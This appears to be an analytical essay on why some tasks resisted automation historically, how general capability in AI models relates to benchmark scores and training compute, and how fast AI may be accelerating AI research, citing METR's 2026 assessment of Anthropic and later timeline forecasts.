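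People still pick most strawberries and other soft fruit for the fresh market by hand. The fruit ripens unevenly, hides under leaves and bruises easily. Tomatoes for canning had some of the same problems until plant breeders in California developed a firm variety that ripened all at once, so engineers never had to build a machine that could pick an ordinary tomato as gently as a person. Growers there switched to mechanical harvesting within a few years in the 1960s, soon after the end of a government programme that had supplied them with Mexican workers.

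### Telephone switchboards

Early telephone companies employed operators to connect each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, didn't replace its last manual exchange until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why the transition took nearly 90 years.

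The limits of the technology explain part of the delay in the first 30 years. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it brought no real savings or improvement in service. By 1917 the equipment could match operators for speed and accuracy, and the company began recommending it for large cities. Its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators.

AT&T also had to rebuild much of its business, because besides connecting calls, operators timed them for billing and helped customers who didn't know a number. Automatic exchanges needed new telephones, directories and accounting methods, and customers had to learn to dial. Callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, so AT&T put letters next to the digits on the dial.

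The company opened its first dial exchange in 1919. Dial service reached 32 percent of its system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, but the rest took almost another four decades. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute this mainly to the size of the remaining towns. The number of possible connections between Q subscribers is

Q × (Q − 1) ÷ 2

A city with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion possible connections, and a town with 2,000 has about two million. In the model, the savings from automation grow in proportion to the number of connections, so the city would save about 500 times as much as the town with only 22.5 times as many subscribers.

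The pattern of adoption fits this explanation. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the data had at least partly automated, compared with 7 percent of places outside the largest 500. The last manual exchange served Santa Catalina Island in California, which had about 2,000 residents.

The last local calls that AT&T automated were among the easiest to connect. Small independent companies had installed some of the earliest automatic switches in rural exchanges, where it was hard to staff a switchboard day and night. Catalina's calls were automated only once the equipment was cheap enough to be worth buying for so few people.

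Some of the operators' other work was harder to automate. When a town switched to dial, the number of operators fell by nearly half, and those who remained handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. They tended to be older, which suggests this work needed more experience.

Weak competition might have slowed automation at AT&T, which was a regulated monopoly, but regulators let it charge more when it invested in equipment, which gave it a reason to automate. Telephone exchanges were also slow to automate under state-owned postal services in other countries. Britain took from 1912 to 1976, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

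### Lift operators and the 1950 census

Bessen followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010. Many disappeared, usually because people no longer wanted the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a different technology replaced it, as with telegraph operators. Only lift operators disappeared largely because a machine took over the work.

People were still operating lifts half a century after the basic automatic lift was invented. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* cites a radio report that the automatic lift dates from 1900 but that Americans took about five decades to feel comfortable using it. This is weak evidence that preference caused the whole delay, because lift controls also improved over those years.

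Bessen's count doesn't measure how much work machines took over, because an occupation stays in the census as long as people still do some part of it. Weavers remained after machines took over 98 percent of the labour in each yard of cloth. Cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. The number of tellers grew by 2 percent a year from 2000 to 2013.

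A technology's effect on an occupation depends partly on how much of the work it covers. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which replaced operators' main task and sharply reduced demand for them, with a tool that handles only an academic's expense reports. The academic can spend the time saved on other work.

Bessen also checked the judgments behind Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast. Frey, Osborne and their colleagues had judged that 37 of 70 occupations, including accountants and couriers, could be fully automated with the technology of the day. Three years later, none had been completely automated. Three years is a short time, especially given how long AT&T took, but the result shows that automating an occupation can be technically feasible years before the occupation disappears.

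### What computers took over first

Computers provide better evidence that difficulty affects the order of automation. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane defined a task as "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. They predicted that computers would replace people in routine tasks and make people more productive at tasks such as solving new problems and persuading others.

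To test this, they combined official descriptions of each occupation with employment data from 1960 to 1998. They ranked jobs by how much of each kind of task they required, on a scale where the average job in 1960 scored 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the average score fell by 8.7 points for routine mental work and 4.3 points for routine manual work. It rose by 6.8 points for non-routine analysis and 11.5 points for management and communication.

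These shifts were largest in industries that adopted computers fastest. The same industries showed no significant shift in the 1960s, before computers were common, so an older trend is less likely to explain the result. However, the job descriptions were a rough measure, and some findings changed when Autor and colleagues used different ones.

Computers therefore took the technically easier tasks first, but a lack of computing power was only part of what made the others hard. Even after the real price of computing had fallen more than a trillionfold, programs could not drive through city traffic or reliably read the handwriting on a cheque. Both tasks depend on tacit skill of the kind Polanyi described, and computers managed them only after machine learning removed the need for written rules. Machine learning needed a lot of compute, but cheaper computing alone would not have been enough.

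### Why people kept these tasks

| Task that people kept | Did a working machine exist? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Handling cloth for sewing | Only for simple steps, from 2026 | Technically hard |
| Picking cotton before the 1940s | No | Technically hard |
| Picking soft fruit | Not for most of the fresh market | Technically hard |
| Driving in city traffic, around 2000 | No | Technically hard |
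| Connecting calls in small towns, 1920s to 1970s | Yes | Too little work to pay for the machine |
| Connecting calls in large cities, around 1920 | Yes | The company had to reorganise |
| Running lifts, 1900 to about 1950 | Yes, at least a basic one | Passengers preferred an operator |

Technical difficulty explains several of these cases, but not the telephone exchanges or, probably, the lifts. The table lists famous examples rather than a representative sample, so we can't use it to estimate what share of leftover work was technically hard. But it does show that forecasters can't infer a task's difficulty from how late machines took it over.

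This affects how forecasters measure the compute gap, because Davidson counts a task as one AI can readily perform only if switching to AI would be profitable. By that standard, a machine in 1930 could not readily connect calls on Catalina, although it could in Los Angeles. If similar cases remain at the end of AI's progress, they will make the gap look wider, and larger training runs may do little to close it.

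### Separate machines and general models

Past machines mostly did one task each. In small-arms production, three workers with specialised machines could shape and fit 125 to 150 musket stocks a day, while a worker with hand tools finished one, according to Atack, Margo and Rhode (2021). Output per worker rose more than fortyfold, but shoemaking needed different machines. An earlier version of Bessen's paper (2015) notes that economic historians typically find this pattern, in which inventors improve one step of production after another over a long period.

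Which tasks were automated last therefore depended partly on when each engineering project became worthwhile. Suppose a machine costs $50 million to develop, and the workers who do the task it would replace are paid a total of $1 million a year for it. Even if the machine cost nothing to run, it would take 50 years to pay for itself, so nobody would build it, however simple the task was.

A general AI model spreads its training cost over many tasks. If a model costs $10 billion to train and can do work that earns $1 trillion a year, the same small task's share of the training cost, divided in proportion to wages, would be only $10,000. A company would still have to pay to adapt and run the model, but it would not need a separate $50 million project. Companies could then automate rare tasks much sooner than in the past, and a larger share of the work left to people would be technically hard,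 or would stay with them because of how work is organised and what people prefer.

The saving is smaller where each task still needs its own equipment and data. The company behind the sewing robots trained them on about 100,000 hours of data. In *机器人会“踩”缝纫机了* (王, 2026), one of the company's managers argues that rivals could build the same hardware or better but lack data from real clothing factories. For sewing, at least, automation in 2026 still looks a lot like the separate engineering projects of the past.

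## Whether general capability raises hard and easy tasks together

A better power loom did nothing for cotton picking, but training that improves a general AI model at one kind of work may improve it at many others too. The main argument against a wide compute gap builds on this in three steps:

1. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so their scores share a common factor, general capability.
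2. More training compute raises that factor.
3. Tasks that look far apart, such as answering emails and planning research, need only slightly different amounts of general capability, so they fall within a short span of compute.

Studies of benchmark scores strongly support the first step, and the second is broadly right. The third step, which determines the width of the gap, has much weaker support.

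### The common factor in benchmark scores

Psychologists noticed over a century ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they attribute this to a single underlying factor. Researchers now apply the same statistics to AI models' test scores.

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analysed scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. The main sample had 96 model versions and 12 benchmarks, four of which stand in for paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first principal component, a single weighted combination of the scores, accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation. The four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

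*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, though its data came from the same firm. Zhu also cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the common factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters.

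The percentage of variation attributed to general capability depends on the tests and the method. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for only about half of the variation across benchmarks that include tests of vision and computer use. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal component analysis treats all variation as shared, including measurement error. Factor models separate out the variation specific to each benchmark. In Zhu's three-factor model, the first factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation the benchmarks shared.

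Some of this shared variation reflects the passage of time. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on any two tests will correlate if the sample includes both old and new models. When Zhu removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicts, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to about 60 percent. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations, which had a median of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between categories. Release dates track real progress, so this drop doesn't show that the common factor is an illusion. But developers may have improved many separate abilities over the same years.

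The common factor is useful for forecasting. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues developed observational scaling laws, which predict performance from the scores of existing models, so researchers don't have to train new models at several sizes. According to Zhu, a few components were enough to predict performance, even on tasks for AI agents.

A single factor still leaves out some of the information that helps predict benchmark scores. When Zhu predicted each work benchmark from the other eleven, three factors did slightly better than one. They lowered the squared error by 0.037, on a scale where the variance of the scores is 1, but one factor did better with prediction methods based on decision trees.

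### One ability or many

Epoch AI found a weak second component. Models that score high on it do relatively well on agent tasks and relatively poorly on vision and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest and OpenAI's models lowest, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

Epoch AI contrasts two explanations of the common factor that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it gets better results on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one.

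The long-tail argument depends on whether the deep or the contingent view is closer to the truth. If the deep view is right, the training runs that automate the remaining easy tasks also bring the hard ones closer to automation. On the contingent view, hard tasks won't be automated until someone invests in them specifically, and that may be delayed indefinitely if the data doesn't exist. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent view, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training environments as stronger evidence.

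Epoch AI suggests checking whether general capability predicts scores on an unusual test that models haven't trained for. Results from 2026 are mixed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robot arms far better than GPT-5.5 did, without robot-specific training, though its ordinary training data may have included something similar. But several of the best general models did little better than guessing when choosing between safety proposals.

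### How compute raises the common factor

Davidson used studies of human brains to roughly estimate how much compute it takes to raise general capability. He concluded that a 10 percent larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. Making a brain ten times larger takes about 24 increases of 10 percent, which would add around 110 points. If training compute grows with the square of a model's size, a model ten times larger needs 100 times more compute. That increase would then take AI from an IQ of 45 to 155, which Davidson thought might be enough to cross the whole gap.

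This calculation extrapolates a correlation among people far beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. Davidson himself objected that machines' abilities are uneven in ways that people's are not. For example, a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally. He therefore took the evidence on brain size and IQ as weak support for a gap of two or three orders of magnitude.

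Things other than compute also raise the common factor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers compare their models by how well they predict text after initial training (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same prediction error and very different capability scores, 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which uses compute but also needs tasks on which a developer can reward good work.

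### Why correlated tasks can lie far apart

Even a perfect correlation between two tasks doesn't show that they need similar amounts of compute. Suppose five models differ only in training compute, and three tasks differ only in how much training compute a model needs to succeed half the time. The success rate follows the same S-shaped curve on each task.

| Training compute | Task A, half at 10²⁴ FLOP | Task B, half at 10²⁵ FLOP | Task C, half at 10³⁰ FLOP |
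|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 27 percent | 12 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 50 percent | 27 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 73 percent | 50 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 88 percent | 73 percent | 1.8 percent |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 95 percent | 88 percent | 4.7 percent |

The models rank in the same order on every task, so the rank correlation between any two tasks is 1. A single factor, compute, explains all the differences between the models. Yet tasks A and B are one order of magnitude of compute apart, while A and C are six apart.

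Epoch AI's capabilities index separates a model's capability from a benchmark's difficulty. It places every model on one scale and fits a curve for each benchmark that shows the expected score at each level of capability. The distance between two curves indicates how much more capability one benchmark requires than the other. To measure the compute gap between easy and hard tasks this way, someone would have to place a representative set of paid tasks on the scale and then convert points on the scale into compute.

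Factor analyses would at first leave out the hardest tasks, which are the ones the long-tail argument is about. If every model scores zero on a task, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tasks. Benchmark designers also have little use for a test that no model can begin to solve.

### Jobs that fall together

Davidson had another reason to expect a narrow gap. Companies might automate little of a job until AI can do nearly all of it. Giving a presentation, for example, involves research, planning, writing, checking and delivery. An AI that can write the slides from a plan may be of little use if someone first has to put the plan into a special format. If most jobs also draw on similar skills, they may become automatable at about the same time.

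The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with a toy model. The model has 100 low-level tasks, and each job needs 90 of them. AI masters the tasks one at a time, in random order. Companies can't use it for any part of a job until it can do 80 of that job's 90 tasks.

If each job needs a random selection of 90 tasks, the model gives these results:

| Low-level tasks AI can do | Jobs that companies can at least partly automate | Jobs that they can fully automate |
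|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.6 percent | 0 percent |
| 87 | 12 percent | 0 percent |
| 88 | 34 percent | 0 percent |
| 89 | 71 percent | 0 percent |
| 90 | 100 percent | Almost 0 percent |
| 99 | 100 percent | 10 percent |
| 100 | 100 percent | 100 percent |

AI does almost no work until it has mastered 85 tasks, and can then help with every job by the time it has mastered 90. If all jobs and tasks have equal weight, 20 percent AI arrives at the 88th task instead of the 20th. If each task also needs 0.05 orders of magnitude more compute than the one before, the compute gap between 20 percent AI and full automation shrinks from 4 orders of magnitude to 0.6. The gap shrinks entirely because useful automation starts later, since full automation takes as much compute as before.

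A long tail would still widen the gap in the toy model, however, because 90 percent of jobs need whichever task AI masters last. If that task took 1,000 times more compute than the 99th, none of those jobs could be fully automated until AI mastered it, and the gap would be about 3.5 orders of magnitude.

The threshold of 80 tasks may also be too strict. Inventors automated weaving one small step at a time, and telephone companies cut the number of operators by nearly half while people still handled enquiries. Davidson acknowledged that the barriers would matter less if the gap took decades to cross, because companies would have time to reorganise. He still gave the argument about barriers a weight of four out of five, the same weight he gave to the differences between domains that pointed to a wide gap.

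### How many capabilities are still missing

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, think AI still lacks several distinct abilities. In a 2025 interview, *AGI is still 30 years away*, Patel asked them when AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does. Erdil said around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner.

Besiroglu reasoned from the previous decade, when training compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude. AI mastered complex games, then language, then abstract reasoning and code, which by his count was roughly one major capability for every three orders of magnitude. Remote work might also require coherence over very long tasks, independent action, and full use of images and sound. At the same rate, these three would take another nine orders of magnitude, but Besiroglu thought compute could grow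 by only three or four more before it used up a sizable share of world output.

Patel objected that once good language models existed, teaching them to reason had taken only a little extra training, perhaps 1 percent more compute. Besiroglu answered that this looked easy only in hindsight, because a developer in 2015 would have needed far more chips, trillions of words of data and many efficiency improvements before that extra training could work.

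Both points weaken the case that each missing capability requires a fixed amount of compute. If reasoning depended on data and several inventions as well as larger training runs, the rate of one capability per three orders of magnitude of compute partly reflects how fast inventions arrived. The rate also depends on how finely someone divides up abilities.

Progress since the interview has been faster than Besiroglu's rate implies, at least on long software tasks. The best models went from tasks of about an hour in early 2025 to tasks of about a working week in November 2026. At Epoch AI's rate, training compute would have grown by a little over one order of magnitude in that time.

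But AI's performance on desk work is still uneven, even though general capability has risen quickly. Erdil's example of this unevenness was Claude playing *Pokémon Red*. Claude got stuck for 48 hours in a cave called Mount Moon, though it could probably give a player decent advice on how to get out. In 2026, AI could prove famous theorems but still failed at most of OpenAI's complex infrastructure coding.

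### Crossing a wide gap quickly

A wide compute gap need not take long to cross if progress speeds up. At half an order of magnitude a year, a gap of eight orders of magnitude takes 16 years to cross. If AI immediately doubled that rate, and the rate then doubled every two years, crossing the gap would take four and a half years.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence that AI research is speeding up. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

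*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports a main estimate of a 1.9 speedup, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Other analyses of the data gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

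Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that researchers mainly improve algorithms, which provide only part of the growth in effective compute. If algorithms normally provide half of that growth and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate.

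Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes, as a simplification, that

speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × experiment compute)

with each quantity relative to its normal level. If experiment compute doesn't change, tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for the fact that each new improvement is harder to find, Cotra suggests that AI may be multiplying researchers' work by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12. Both figures are very uncertain, but the formula shows how a shortage of experiment compute can turn a tenfold gain in labour into a much smaller gain in progress.

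### Forecasts after METR's assessment

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts sharply in response. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the project's timelines were only slightly shorter than before. Even in the project's most aggressive model, there was less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, which is roughly the factor METR's estimates imply.

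Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group used several methods to estimate the date:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Forecasting model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
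| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's speedup for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems because they rely heavily on data from one company. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, several of the dates will be too early.

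Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Erdil's date for nearly the same milestone was 17 years later. He expected large increases in compute to become harder to afford, while Lifland and colleagues expect AI to keep finding ways to do more with the compute available.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

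Anthropic may have gained from a change in training methods that OpenAI had made earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast that year, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled only in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes, each company may have sped up just once, and AI's help with research may explain little of the increase. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks that AI explains most of the acceleration now.

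Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that OpenAI's prediction error fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Nine months at the faster rate would reduce it as much as about five years at the slower one. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up initial training for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the decline should slow once the company has caught up.

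### Where faster research helps

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Much of the public evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI was already strongest.

Faster research could still help where data is scarce, since better algorithms can learn more from each example. Generalist's robots, for example, became far more reliable while the company's dataset only about doubled. But someone still has to record enough different objects and places, or build a simulator that represents them well. For judgments without clear feedback, researchers would have to find a new way to recognise good work, and faster research may not produce one.

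Faster thinking saves little time when experiments take a fixed time. Suppose a drug project takes five years, one of thinking and four of waiting for patients to respond. AI that did the thinking ten times as fast would shorten the project to 4.1 years. It could save more time by choosing better drugs and avoiding failed trials, if it had learned which drugs were likely to work.

Hardware also takes time to build. Davidson guessed that even if the world urgently wanted more chips, their number would grow by only about 25 percent a year, partly because a new chip factory takes two to five years to build. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about ten years. AI can design better chips in the meantime, and total compute capacity can grow much faster than Davidson's estimate for the number of chips. Epoch AI puts its growth at 2.6-fold a year. Better chips can help train the models that control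 robots, but manufacturing the robots still takes time.
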